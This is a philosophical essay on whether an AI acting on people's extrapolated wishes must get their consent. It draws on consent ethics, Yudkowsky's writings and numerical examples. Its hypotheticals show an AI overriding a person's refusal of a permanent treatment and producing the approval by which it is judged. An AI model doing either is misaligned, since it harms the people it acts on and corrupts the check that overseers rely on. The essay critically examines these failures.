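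1. An AI can be wrong about what a person would want.
2. Nobody can undo some of the things it may do because of such a mistake.
3. If the AI asks the person first, the answer is a check that the extrapolation does not control.

The conclusion is that the AI must not act on a person without their consent.

The conclusion that consent must come first goes further than the premises. They concern permanent mistakes, so they give the AI little reason to ask before it opens two boxes and lets Fred look inside. They also show only that asking is useful. The claim that the AI *must* ask needs another premise, either that the mistakes consent prevents are worse than the loss of the good acts it blocks, or that acting on people without permission is wrong in itself.

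### Two reasons for asking

An AI that was never wrong about what people would want would have no need to ask them if asking served only to catch errors. But if acting on people without permission wrongs them, this AI must still ask Ruth and leave her alone if she refuses, even though she would want the treatment if she knew more and thought longer.

Everyday cases suggest that permission matters in its own right. Suppose a neighbour lets himself into your house while you are away and tidies it exactly as you would have liked. You have lost nothing, but you may reasonably mind, because it wasn't his decision. Faden and Beauchamp's account of authorisation in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986) explains why. Someone who authorises an act gives another person the right to do it and takes on some of the responsibility for it. Predicting your wishes accurately did not give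 the neighbour that right.

The AI does not have Ruth's permission just because a better-informed Ruth would give it. A defender of the AI might say that it does, and Yudkowsky's mailing-list message of June 2004, in which the AI's decisions stand in for those of extrapolated humankind, encourages this view. But Ruth has not made the decision, and you are not bound by a contract that you would have signed but were never offered. The AI's forecast that Ruth would agree is *predicted approval*, which is not permission even if the forecast is accurate.

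Whether consent must come first depends on whether people have authority over their own lives, regardless of how well those lives go. Someone who judges acts only by their results will value consent as a way to detect mistakes, and will give it up once there is a better way. Those who believe people have this authority will require even a perfect AI to get consent, but they will have to explain how it should treat people who can't give consent at all.

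### Earlier versions of the argument

Yudkowsky accepted a rule like this for human beings when he said that a helper should stop where a friend would still disagree. He added that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, though he noted that society makes dangerous exceptions, as with parents and children. He expected the precautions for a superintelligence to be different because it is not human.

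An AI need not share the human taste for interfering, although the people who choose its idealising procedure may have it. But until someone has verified that the AI extrapolates better than a friend does, Yudkowsky's worry about bad extrapolation applies to it too, and more strongly, because it can do more permanent damage. His remark about the politician also applies, since an AI would claim to be following Fred's volition whether or not it was right about him.

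The 2004 proposal does not require asking people first. Yudkowsky (2004) announced it in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, joking that if he heard no objections before the Singularity (the expected arrival of superhuman intelligence), he would assume that the whole human species was okay with the plan. The joke relies on the common view that people have not agreed to something they have never heard of.

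Consent had come up four years earlier on the Extropians mailing list, where futurists discussed such technologies. One writer in the thread suggested telling a sufficiently clever AI that "we think" it ought to get informed consent before harming anyone, and letting it work out whether that was right. The writer doubted that a computer could arrive at the idea of informed consent without much knowledge or experience of the world. Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Informed consent and the exoself*, replied to Yudkowsky that if the AI's main task was to find out what it ought to do, people could leave questions like informed consent to the AI, as the expert.

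That would defeat the purpose of a check. An AI that may reason its way out of asking will do so whenever it wrongly concludes that it needn't ask, so builders who want consent to catch errors have to set the requirement independently of the extrapolation. They may set a bad rule. In a November 2005 exchange on SL4, another mailing list on advanced AI, one participant warned against imposing badly thought-out rules on the whole of future history. Another, who wanted less extrapolation than Yudkowsky did, agreed that an AI must interpret people's wishes with some intelligence to avoid killing them by granting a foolish one. A consent rule is compatible with that, because it restricts what the AI may do to people without requiring it to do whatever they ask, so the AI could still refuse to grant Fred's fatal wish.

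### Overriding people who are screaming

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore opposed such overriding as a failure of intelligence, not just of morality. He was responding to scenarios in which an AI with friendly instructions does something terrible. In one of them, a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. The online version of his essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, quotes this scenario from a 2012 article by Gary Marcus.

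Loosemore's narrow point was that such an AI forces something on people while they scream in protest, and claims they asked for it. He denied that anyone could call this behaviour both intelligent and sane. He concluded that the AIs in these scenarios are too incoherent to be plausible, and that a real one would probably detect the incoherence and modify itself to become more stable.

This argument is weak against an AI whose goal really is to maximise pleasure. Such an AI could understand that people object and carry on, because their objections have no bearing on its goal. The argument is stronger against an AI that is trying to follow people's wishes, because their protests are evidence about what they want.

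Even so, such an AI can override a protest without contradicting itself. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that Ruth would want the treatment on reflection. It thinks she is afraid of hospitals, so it expects a 90 per cent chance that she will protest even if it is right, and a 100 per cent chance if it is wrong. When she protests, its confidence drops only to 94.5 per cent. A nurse who vaccinates a crying toddler reasons in much the same way and is usually right.

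Loosemore's argument works best when nearly everyone protests. If an AI concludes that all of humankind is wrong about what it wants, the AI has good reason to suspect its own model. When Ruth is the only one protesting, the AI will reliably stop only if her refusal is binding, whatever the AI infers from it.

### What makes consent valid

A "yes" isn't always consent. Writers on medical ethics usually list five elements of informed consent: someone discloses the facts, and the patient understands them, acts voluntarily, is competent, and consents. Faden and Beauchamp think this list reflects the concerns of doctors and courts too closely. A surgeon about to have an operation she knows well can give informed consent without anyone telling her anything. They define informed consent as a patient intentionally authorising a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without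 substantial control by others.

They distinguish authorising something from merely going along with it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal hasn't given permission for it, and many patients submit to doctors in the same way. In an American survey they cite, one of the most common explanations of "informed consent" was that patients let the doctor do whatever is necessary or best. Many people might submit in this way to an AI that already runs their hospital, bank and heating.

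Institutions need rules they can check, such as a signature or a minimum age, but these don't always match real consent. Faden and Beauchamp describe a North Carolina law under which a signed form counted as valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient hadn't. They also imagine Carol, who is 19 and has thought for years about giving a kidney to her twin. She understands the operation and agrees to it, but this has no legal effect because the minimum age in her state is 21. An AI that collects a click on "I agree" may satisfy the rules without having the user's consent.

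Information can also be missing without anyone having lied. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, discusses an example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis that once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney is unwilling to store anything a dictator has owned. In one version, Candace knows all this and keeps quiet. In the second version, neither of them knows where the skis came from, so Candace is blameless, but Courtney has still agreed to something she would have refused if she had known. On Taylor's view, this kind of ignorance can undermine Courtney's consent even though it doesn't make the decision any less her own.

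An AI that sincerely but wrongly tells Ruth that the treatment won't affect her pleasure in music is like the innocent Candace. If Ruth agrees on that basis, and would have refused had she known the truth, her consent is defective and neither of them can tell. So the AI can't confirm that her consent is valid just by checking that it told her everything it believes.

Refusal has no such conditions. Yudkowsky imagined a Fred who won't consider that the diamond might be in box B, won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and is still indignant when he finds box A empty. Yudkowsky called this Fred's volition muddled, and Fred is certainly ill-informed. But a patient can refuse an operation without understanding it. Permission requires an informed "yes", so an uninformed "no" leaves the AI without permission, as it was before it asked.

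A person who cannot understand the AI's reasons cannot give informed consent to a particular act, but could still authorise the AI in general terms. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient might autonomously hand all her treatment decisions to a physician, and someone could do the same with an AI. This would answer the complaint that acting without permission is wrong, but it would catch none of the AI's errors, because the person would never examine any particular proposal.

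### Changing one's mind

A person who gives such a general authorisation may later want to withdraw it. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues that they must always be able to, at least when they have consented to something serious that another person will do to their body. She accepts that a gift of property can be final. Her main example is a 2013 video in which a woman, Jessica, stands on a cliff, about to make a hundred-metre drop on a rope. She repeatedly tells her boyfriend, Clayton, that she doesn't want him to push her, but he does. In an interview, Jessica said that earlier in the day she had told him to push her if she couldn't jump. Sun concludes that Clayton pushed her without consent, because she had withdrawn it.

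Sun's argument from information starts from the fact that we need to know more before a final decision than before one we can change. Jessica could have watched dozens of videos of the jump without learning how she would feel on the edge. You might also know everything about a dress and still not know enough to promise to wear it unaltered in a year, because your body or taste may change. So the earlier consent is valid when the person gives it, but only until they withdraw it.

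Sun puts more weight on an argument from *bodily integrity*, by which she means the body's role as the point where a person's experience meets the rest of the world. A terrified person may be unable to make a considered choice, but she still experiences what others do to her body. Sun holds that we have no authority to take away our future selves' power to protect themselves from what others do to their bodies, even when they are less rational than we are now.

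Dougherty disagrees about some of these cases. He thinks that a present refusal normally overrides earlier consent, but not when the person is out of their mind. If a patient agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop, Dougherty thinks it plausible that the surgeon may carry on. Sun regards carrying on as a violation. She points out that if someone agrees to sex knowing that she will be afraid, and then becomes too afraid to continue, a partner who ignores her has raped her. Sun thinks the standard for withdrawing consent should be low because it is wrong to act on a person's body without permission, but not usually wrong to hold back when one has it.

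Suppose Ruth decides in spring that she does want the treatment. She tells the AI to give it to her in autumn even if she objects, and in autumn she objects. Under Dougherty's exception, the AI has to judge whether her objection comes from a disturbed mind, a judgement it may get wrong. Sun's rule requires no such judgement. It does prevent people from binding themselves in advance, which they sometimes have good reason to do, as an alcoholic might before a party. But when the act is permanent, losing that option seems less bad than letting an AI decide which of Ruth's objections count.

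People can still consent to permanent acts. Patients validly agree to amputations, and Sun denies only that they can give up the right to change their minds before the operation. Once the leg is gone, it is too late for the surgeon to stop. A patient who changes her mind then can ask for whatever repair is possible and refuse further treatment, but on Sun's view she still consented to the operation.

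The right to withdraw is therefore most useful before and during a permanent act, and an AI can make it more or less useful. It could ask Ruth again on the morning of the treatment instead of relying on a form from six months earlier. It could divide the treatment into stages, with safe stopping points between them. It could offer the month on a low dose, after which her temper would return if she did nothing. If it completes the treatment in a second, immediately after she agrees, she has no time to use her right to withdraw.

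Some treatments would also remove the ability to refuse later ones. Calm Ruth can still refuse surgery, but if the treatment made her agree to whatever the AI proposed, consenting to it would give up every future refusal at once. According to Sun's argument, nobody has the authority to do that.

### How many mistakes asking would catch

An example with invented numbers can test the claim that a person's answer is a check on the AI. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, 950 good for the person and 50 bad. When it asks, people refuse 20 per cent of the good ones, through caution or misunderstanding. If they judge well, they also refuse 80 per cent of the bad ones. If the AI's explanation contains the same error as the proposal, they may refuse only 10 per cent of the bad ones. As in the earlier example, a good act is worth +10 and a bad one −200.

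| | The AI acts without asking | People judge well | The explanation shares the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good acts | 950 | 760 | 760 |
| Bad acts | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Bad acts as a share of all acts | 5.0% | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| Total value | −500 | +5,600 | −1,400 |

Asking removes four fifths of the bad acts and turns a loss into a large gain when people judge well. When the explanation misleads them, the proposals they accept are worse on average than the ones the AI started with, and the total is worse than if it had never asked. In general, asking lowers the share of bad acts only if people refuse bad proposals more often than good ones.

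The misleading check can still be worth using. It stops five bad acts but also blocks 190 good ones, which is worthwhile if a bad act does more than 38 times as much harm as a good one does good. If the good acts provide small conveniences and the bad ones cause deaths, people should prefer even this poor check to none.

When people judge well, they refuse 230 proposals, 190 of which would have been good for them. Carrying out all 230 would still do net harm, with a total of 190 × 10 − 40 × 200 = −6,100. An AI that reviewed the record could truthfully report that more than four in five refusals were mistakes, but it would be wrong to suggest ignoring refusals in future. It should respect every one of these refusals unless it has some further way to tell which are mistaken. It can't rely on its confidence in its own proposal, because it made the bad proposals in good faith too.

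### Whether the answer is independent

How often people refuse bad proposals depends partly on who explains them. In the discussion of Loosemore's essay, a critic suggested that a clever enough AI wouldn't need force to put people on the drip, because it could get them to want it. Loosemore had no objection to Buddhist monks asking for something similar, but he dismissed as guesswork the idea that an AI could persuade everyone else.

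*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. People may be more careful about agreeing to a permanent change of character than about giving to charity, so the result doesn't show that an AI could talk everyone into a dopamine drip. But it does make it unsafe to assume that the AI can't influence a person's answer.

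An AI could exert that influence without saying anything false. If the real Ruth is as sensitive to the order of the arguments as the simulated one, whoever presents them can determine her answer by choosing the order. An AI that is confident she would want the treatment will naturally begin with the argument it finds convincing.

People may also agree because they have stopped paying attention. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of the company's programming agent approved 93 per cent of its requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't show whether users were catching bad requests. If 50 of every 1,000 requests were bad, the 70 refusals might include all of them. But if users refused at random, they would stop only three or four, and about 5 per cent of the approved actions would still be bad. To find out, someone would have to mix known bad requests in with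 the real ones and count how many of the bad ones users refuse.

The premise that the person's answer is an independent check on the extrapolation is therefore true only under certain conditions. Ruth needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the AI, such as her own doctor, or patients who tried the treatment and patients who turned it down. A second AI would help less if its developers had trained it on the same mistaken records. She also needs time, and few enough requests that she reads each one. Builders can arrange most of this when other people can check the facts. It is much harder when only the AI understands the reasons for its proposal.

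### What AI companies ask of their models

Companies already give their models some rules about asking first. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions, and says that the moment before one is generally when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own initiative that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. OpenAI included similar rules in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Models should keep side effects small, particularly any that are hard to reverse, and should generally confirm longer plans with the user. They should also take special care to verify the details before a costly or irreversible step, such as permanently deleting a file.

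Neither company required confirmation before every irreversible act. Judging what someone "would prohibit if asked" also relies on the model's prediction, so a mistake about that person can affect whether the model asks for confirmation.

These rules also differ from the consent argument in whose permission they require. The model confirms with its user or the business that deployed it, but the act may affect someone else. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to email the whole office about an employee's illness. If the agent asks him to confirm and he says yes, it has followed the confirmation rule, even though the employee hasn't consented. Other rules, such as those on privacy, may still stop the message.

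### People who cannot consent

A strict rule against acting on anyone without their consent would forbid treating infants, unconscious patients and many people with dementia. Faden and Beauchamp think someone else should authorise treatment for people who can't decide for themselves. They base this on the duty to benefit people rather than on respect for their choices. So the claim that acting without consent is always wrong can only apply to people who are able to give or refuse consent.

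An infant has no settled values to extrapolate from, and what she would want as an adult depends heavily on how others raise her. Her parents therefore act as *proxies* and decide for her by judging what is good for her. If an AI both proposed a treatment and authorised it as her proxy, nobody would check its proposal. A separate proxy can check it, but can fall for a bad explanation as easily as a patient can, and may also gain from the decision. Ruth's family would make poor proxies for her because they enjoy the quiet. Sun adds that children who can't make considered choices still experience what others do to their bodies, so a doctor who rightly treats a struggling child still overrides something that matters.

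Some people with dementia wrote an *advance directive* while they were competent, stating how others should treat them if they lost that competence. A directive is useful against extrapolation error because it doesn't depend on the AI's model of the person. The difficulty comes when the person later seems to want something else. Sun considers someone who signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment and now, with dementia, wants to receive it. She thinks it would be wrong to let this person die. Ronald Dworkin argued the opposite in *Life's Dominion* (1993), saying that wishes formed while a person was competent keep their authority.

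An AI could try to settle this by working out which of the two is the real person, but it would be relying on its extrapolation again. In Sun's case, the safer course is to give the treatment, because doctors can stop it later but can't reverse the patient's death. But if the directive asks for treatment and the patient now fights off the nurses every morning, each choice does harm that nobody can fully reverse, and someone other than the AI should decide.

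Emergencies leave no time to ask, but many still allow a temporary measure instead of a permanent one. If the AI had waited a day before switching off Tom's ventilator, his sister would have arrived with his letter. Sometimes there is no temporary measure, as when a surgeon must remove an unconscious woman's crushed leg or let her die. The surgeon should operate, and may rely on the prediction that she would approve. But her need justifies the operation, and the prediction is only evidence of what she needs, so the surgeon can't treat it as permission for anything that could wait until she wakes up.

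People who can speak and are refusing are a harder exception. Sun accepts that a family may be right to commit a suicidal relative to hospital while he begs them not to, but she thinks they still infringe his bodily integrity and that it is fitting for them to feel guilty. If she is right, refusal is a very strong reason against acting but not always a decisive one. An AI's builders then have to decide who may declare a case exceptional. If the AI may do so whenever it judges someone too disturbed to decide, the exception could include Ruth.

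### Competence is not agreement

*Competence* is the ability to perform a task, which for consent is making the particular decision. Faden and Beauchamp stress that a person can be competent to decide about a simple procedure but not a complicated one, or competent this week and not next. Abilities vary by degree, so someone has to choose which ones matter, how much of each is enough, and how to test for them. All three choices involve value judgements. Some of the tests Faden and Beauchamp mention require only that the patient be able to express a preference. One of the most demanding requires her to understand the procedure, weigh its risks and benefits, and make a *prudent* decision.

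That last requirement would let an AI count Ruth's refusal as proof that she is incompetent to refuse. If the AI did this to everyone who refused, all 1,000 proposals in the earlier example would go ahead, including the 50 bad ones, and asking would achieve nothing. If it dismissed half of the refusals of good proposals and half of the refusals of bad ones, 30 bad acts would go ahead instead of 10, and the share of bad acts would rise from 1.3 to 3.4 per cent. English law rules out this reasoning through the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which forbids treating a person as unable to decide merely because their decision is unwise.

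The principle has hard cases. *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (Tan et al., 2006) describes a small group of patients, most of whom passed a standard test of competence. One said that death was preferable to gaining weight. Many people believe that a patient in mortal danger who says this is not competent to refuse treatment, even if she understands every fact about her condition. If they are right, a test of understanding and reasoning alone will miss some people whose illness determines their decision. But the doctors in such a case have evidence of illness that predates the refusal and that other doctors can examine. The AI's evidence against Ruth is that she has turned down something it believes she would want.

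A common compromise is a *sliding scale*, on which a patient must show more ability to decide when more is at stake. An American presidential commission proposed one in the early 1980s. It seems sensible when a doctor and patient agree about the stakes, but an AI that overestimates the value of calm will also overestimate how much Ruth would lose by refusing. It will then require more ability from her than from someone who said yes, so the error that led the AI to make its proposal will also make it harder for her to refuse.

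Somebody other than the AI should therefore assess competence and estimate the stakes. The assessor should test people who agree as well as people who refuse, since a confused "yes" to a permanent act is at least as dangerous as a confused "no". Competence depends on the decision, so the assessor must wait until the person has heard the proposal, but can test them before anyone knows their answer.

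## Whether approval given afterwards can make it right

Suppose the AI treats Ruth despite her refusal, and five years later she says she is glad. Its builders might argue that she has now given the permission it lacked. Many psychiatrists think similarly about compulsory treatment. *Coercion in psychiatric care* calls this the "thank you" test, the belief that patients' later gratitude makes up for what a psychiatrist did against their will.

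Ruth's gladness could amount to several things, and they don't carry equal weight:

- *Subsequent consent.* She thinks about what the AI did, including that it acted without her permission, and approves.
- *Gratitude.* She is pleased with how things turned out, but may still think that the AI had no business treating her.
- *Absence of complaint.* She says nothing, perhaps because she doesn't mind, has never thought about it or sees no point in objecting.
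- *Predicted approval.* This is only the AI's forecast, and she herself hasn't done anything yet.

An AI that checks on its patients will mostly see thanks and silence, and may record both as consent.

### The case for consent after the fact

Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that "future-oriented consent" limits what parents may do to their children. A parent who sends a reluctant child to school is betting that the child will eventually see why. Rosemary Carter defended the idea at more length in 1977. Chwang, who set out to revive it in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009), says critics attacked Carter's version so effectively that most philosophers came to mention it only in passing.

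Chwang starts from the agreed point that prior consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. He then argues that each of the objections to subsequent consent applies to prior consent as well. Since nobody rejects prior consent because of these objections, he concludes that they aren't good reasons to reject subsequent consent.

If he is right, subsequent consent could justify some acts that nobody can get permission for in time, such as research on emergency patients, without anyone having to claim that doctors know best. In his most persuasive case, which comes from John Stuart Mill, an officer sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and, with no time to warn him, grabs him. The man will almost certainly say afterwards that he doesn't mind.

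Chwang defines the attitude behind consent as "not minding". Consent requires you to consider the act and give up any claim to compensation for it, but you don't have to want the act. You can agree to go to a friend's favourite restaurant, for example, while preferring your own. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and only then asked permission. Chwang had no wish for the citation, but he didn't mind it and said so.

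This definition separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You can be glad that he did it and still demand that he pay for the bag. The definition also separates consent from silence, because someone with no attitude to an act has not decided that she doesn't mind it.

### Whether the objections succeed

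Peter Gardner objected in 1983 that consenting, like giving permission, concerns the present or the future. Chwang replies that people can plainly have the attitude of not minding after the event. But that attitude may not have the same effect as consent given beforehand. A creditor who forgives a debt gives up a claim that she has only because the debtor owed her money. If Ruth gives up her claim against the AI, she may likewise be settling a wrong rather than showing that there was none. Chwang himself wonders whether subsequent consent might be a kind of forgiveness, though he doesn't insist on it. That comparison weakens his case, because forgiving someone implies that they did something wrong.

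Donald VanDeVeer made a similar point in terms of rights. A person has a right until she gives it up, so Ruth still had hers when the AI treated her, and he found it "surpassingly mysterious" how her later consent could remove it. Chwang answers that future events often give people powers in the present. A bank will lend you money today because you will repay it later. But you can have the money today because the bank agrees today, and it still authorised the loan even if you never repay. Nobody with authority over Ruth's character made a similar decision before her treatment, so I don't think this comparison supports the AI.

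VanDeVeer also objected that subsequent consent leaves morality to chance. If Ruth would have approved after a year but a car kills her after a month, her approval never comes. Chwang distinguishes judging an act by what actually happens from judging it by what the person acting could reasonably expect. On the first approach, prior consent is also vulnerable to chance, since somebody could tamper with the evidence so that a surgeon operates on a patient who refused. On the second, the deceived surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did someone who had excellent reason to expect approval that never came.

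This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it helps an AI very little. If permission depends on actual approval, the AI can't know when it acts whether it is permitted to. If permission depends on a reasonable expectation of approval, then, as Chwang acknowledges, "consent conveys no power at all", and the justified expectation is what makes the act permissible. For an AI, that expectation is just predicted approval. The mistake about Ruth that led the AI to treat her could also have led it to expect her thanks.

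Timing also matters in practice. Suppose an AI wants to treat 100 people, of whom 90 would approve and 10 would object, whether asked before or after. If it asks first, it leaves the 10 alone, but if it asks afterwards, it finds out who they are only once it has changed them. Chwang accepts that subsequent consent may often be too uncertain to rely on, but sees this as a reason to restrict its use, not to reject it in principle. For permanent acts, that restriction could rule out almost every use.

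Tziporah Kasachkoff asked in the title of a 1994 article whether gratitude makes paternalism okay. Chwang agrees that gratitude isn't consent, and says critics have wrongly treated the two as the same. In VanDeVeer's example, a gang knocks you out, so you miss a plane that later explodes. You would be glad to have missed the flight, but you could still want the gang prosecuted. Chwang's reply protects his theory, but it rules out most of the evidence the AI's builders would like to use, such as Ruth's smile and her high score on a satisfaction survey.

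Kasachkoff also asked what follows if a person becomes grateful for an act and later regrets it. Chwang points out that people change their minds before an act as well, and that the latest answer doesn't always count most. A sober "no" yesterday may outweigh a drunken "yes" today. He reports Joel Feinberg's proposal that the most voluntary choice should count, with a tie perhaps going to the earlier one. By that rule, Ruth's informed refusal stands unless her later approval is more voluntary. But Chwang's comparison leaves out that the AI can wait for Ruth to make up her mind if she wavers before the treatment, whereas if she approves in year five and regrets it in year ten, it is too late to stop the treatment.

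The most serious case Chwang considers is a man who forces sex on women who refuse, expecting them to change their attitude afterwards. This is rape, whatever they say later. Chwang first suggests that if a woman neither welcomed the encounter nor minded it afterwards, the man was "arguably" permitted to act. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the theory. His second reply, that in sexual matters a refusal at the time outweighs consent given at another time, is better. It also explains why consent given yesterday doesn't permit sex that someone refuses today.

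But a permanent change to someone's temperament seems at least as intimate. If refusal has this extra weight in that case too, Ruth's refusal outweighs her later approval even on Chwang's view. His defence works best for acts like grabbing the man at the bridge, where there was no chance to ask and he had not refused.

### When the act produces the approval

Also, unlike the man at the bridge, who judges the officer with the same mind he had before, Ruth judges the AI with a mind that it has altered.

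In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who tells an AI, "Do what I want". The AI scores the world by how strongly he wants something and how much of it exists. If he weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, the score is 20. If he strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y, the score is 60. Suppose X is hard to obtain and Y is iron atoms. The AI will then do best by making the programmer strongly want iron atoms and producing a great many of them, and the altered programmer would not object.

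Yudkowsky argued that patches to this design fail:

- If the AI ignores how strongly the programmer wants things, it still has a reason to make him want something that it is certain to be able to supply.
- If it may not change him at all, it can't talk to him, because talking to someone changes them.
- If it may not change him in certain listed ways, it has a reason to look for a way that isn't on the list.

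He compared two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, the first works out what 2 + 3 is. The second works out what it will display, so any number it displays is correct. An AI that judges its treatment of Ruth only by whether she approves afterwards works like the second calculator, because it can't be wrong if it can produce her approval.

One remedy is to judge each change by the values people had before it, but if those values always take priority, people can never learn that they were mistaken. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post tested this remedy with a case in which someone reprograms everybody, including the victims, to like murder. One said that the AI should change people back, and that he wouldn't take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. The reply was that a visitor from 1800 might likewise refuse to listen to arguments against slavery.

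So it matters how the change came about. Chwang thinks that approval produced by brainwashing is worthless, whether given before or after the act, because brainwashing bypasses the person's reasoning. But parents also instil many of the values by which their children later judge them, usually without doing anything wrong. Chwang says some causes of approval are legitimate and others aren't, but leaves open how to tell them apart.

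Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses the same problem using an example from John Rawls. A psychiatrist gives a patient shock therapy that replaces one of her philosophical beliefs with another, and she later endorses both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought her endorsement irrelevant. Howard agrees that it is worthless if the treatment simply implanted it, since the psychiatrist would then be justifying the treatment by an approval that the treatment itself produced. But Howard thinks Rawls dismissed her endorsement too quickly, because all our values have causes, and the patient may by now have reasons for her new ones that she can defend independently.

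This helps with many ordinary cases. Someone whose parents made her learn the piano can say what she gets from playing, and others can assess her answer. She could also have ended up hating it, as many children do. It is less clear that Ruth can give this kind of defence. She gives reasons if she says that she sleeps better and has kept more friends, but if she says only that none of it bothers her any more, she may be reporting an effect of the treatment.

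### Experiences that nobody can judge beforehand

Ruth's later approval can also be seen more favourably. The philosopher L. A. Paul has written about *transformative experiences*, which change what people value and which they can't fully understand beforehand. Becoming a parent and emigrating are common examples. If calm is like this, Ruth refused something she couldn't properly imagine, and calm Ruth, who has lived both ways, might seem the better judge.

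Medical ethicists have recently disputed how such experiences affect informed consent. Joona Räsänen argued that abortion can be transformative, so a person can't fully grasp beforehand what it will mean to her, and her consent may be less stable than people assume. Sakr (2025), in *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, replied that the law requires doctors to disclose the material risks and reasonable alternatives, and the patient to choose voluntarily, but doesn't require her to predict how her values will change. Sakr added that continuing a pregnancy is at least as unpredictable, yet nobody demands a higher standard of consent for giving birth, so if transformative experience undermines consent to abortion, it also undermines consent to continuing a pregnancy.

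Sakr is right that the law could hardly work otherwise, because the same doubt would apply to organ donation and high-risk surgery. This doesn't settle how a person should choose when she can't imagine the result. He would offer her support, such as unbiased information, counselling that doesn't push her towards one option, and protection from coercion.

Ruth's refusal leaves the AI without permission even if it was uninformed, so the AI can't use the same uncertainty to dismiss it. Calm Ruth is also not a neutral judge of both lives. Sobel's worry about ideal advisers applies to her too, since after years of calm she may no longer be able to appreciate what her temper was good for.

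### Why "I'll be glad I did it" can mislead

Even sincere, well-informed and reasonable approval may fail to show that an act was right. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) starts with a harmless example of this reasoning. Harman was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film, realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work.

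Harman then considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can correctly predict that she will love the child and will not wish she had waited, and that later attitude would not be irrational. Harman still thinks the girl should clearly wait, because having a child so young would make her education and much else harder.

The argument seems to rest on a principle Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in future, and you won't be worse informed or a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A parallel principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, so a well-informed future self is like an expert. But reasonable preferences can change without new information, because who we love changes. Because she loves her son, a mother can reasonably prefer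 a world with him in it to one that would have gone better in other ways. Before she conceives him, he does not exist for her to love, so she lacks that reason.

This may be the best explanation of how Ruth could be glad without the AI having been right. Suppose that after the treatment she meets a quiet man who would have avoided her before, and they have a daughter. Ruth wouldn't now wish the treatment undone, and she wouldn't be deluded. But she values the treatment because she loves her daughter, who didn't exist when the AI was deciding. At that time, Ruth had good reason to refuse.

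Harman's most disputed example concerns parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives some deaf people access to sound. If they decide against it, he will probably grow up glad to be deaf, and they will love him as he is. She argues that being glad later that they refused the implant doesn't show that they should refuse it. She also assumes that being deaf is considerably worse than being hearing, an assumption many deaf people reject and Howard doesn't accept. The argument against the principle needs only the weaker claim that the parents need not now prefer to leave him deaf.

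In this case and the fourteen-year-old's, the person can expect to be glad whatever she chooses. Harman argues against choosing the option she would be *more* glad of, using the example of Mary, who has four children and can only just cope. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the child, she will love it so much that she can't bear the thought of its not existing. If she doesn't, she will feel only mild relief at having been sensible. Choosing by strength of feeling would therefore lead her to have the child, which is the worse choice. An AI that ranked its options by how grateful people would be could make the same mistake, choosing acts that create strong attachments over acts that quietly keep people out of trouble.

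Harman still thinks expecting to be glad about a choice is usually a good sign. She will be glad she worked on her paper because working was the better choice, so her gladness is evidence that it was. It stops being good evidence if she knows it will be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from love for someone or from an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have been. At least the last of these probably applies to Ruth.

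### Comparing the two outcomes

Howard thinks Harman's exceptions exclude too much. Piano lessons and camping trips also shape who children become, and it seems wrong for parents to ignore whether their children will appreciate them. She proposes that predicting someone will be glad of an act justifies it only if we can also predict that they would have regretted its absence, and only if both attitudes are reasonable.

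Howard's main case is an old story about the Fratellini family of clowns. One of them recalled with approval that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father might have correctly predicted this approval. But he also knew that he was taking away most of the other lives his son could lead, so he couldn't tell whether the boy would really value clowning or merely accept what was left. Philosophers call the second attitude an *adaptive preference*. If the father had left his son's legs alone, the boy would have approved of that too, and nobody would have had reason to doubt his approval. Howard concludes that the father should have trusted that approval instead.

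The same comparison counts against treating Ruth. She will probably be glad whether or not the AI treats her, but the treatment makes people less inclined to object, whereas if the AI leaves her alone, it has done nothing to produce her attitude.

In a stricter version of the test, we also check whether she would have approved of the *opposite* change. Suppose a second treatment makes people permanently more fiery. If fiery Ruth would be as pleased with her treatment as calm Ruth is with hers, then we learn from her approval that people tend to like who they have become, but not which treatment was better for her. Now suppose a treatment is equally likely to be good or bad for someone. If 95 per cent of the people it benefits later approve, and so do 90 per cent of those it harms, then a patient's approval raises the chance that it was good for her only from 50 to about 51 per cent. If just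 30 per cent of those it harms approve, the chance rises to 76 per cent.

A bad act can pass this test because calm people tend to accept what has happened to them, while fiery people tend to resent it. Calm Ruth might therefore approve of her treatment while fiery Ruth was furious about hers. The AI would conclude that calm was better, although it had only found that calm people complain less.

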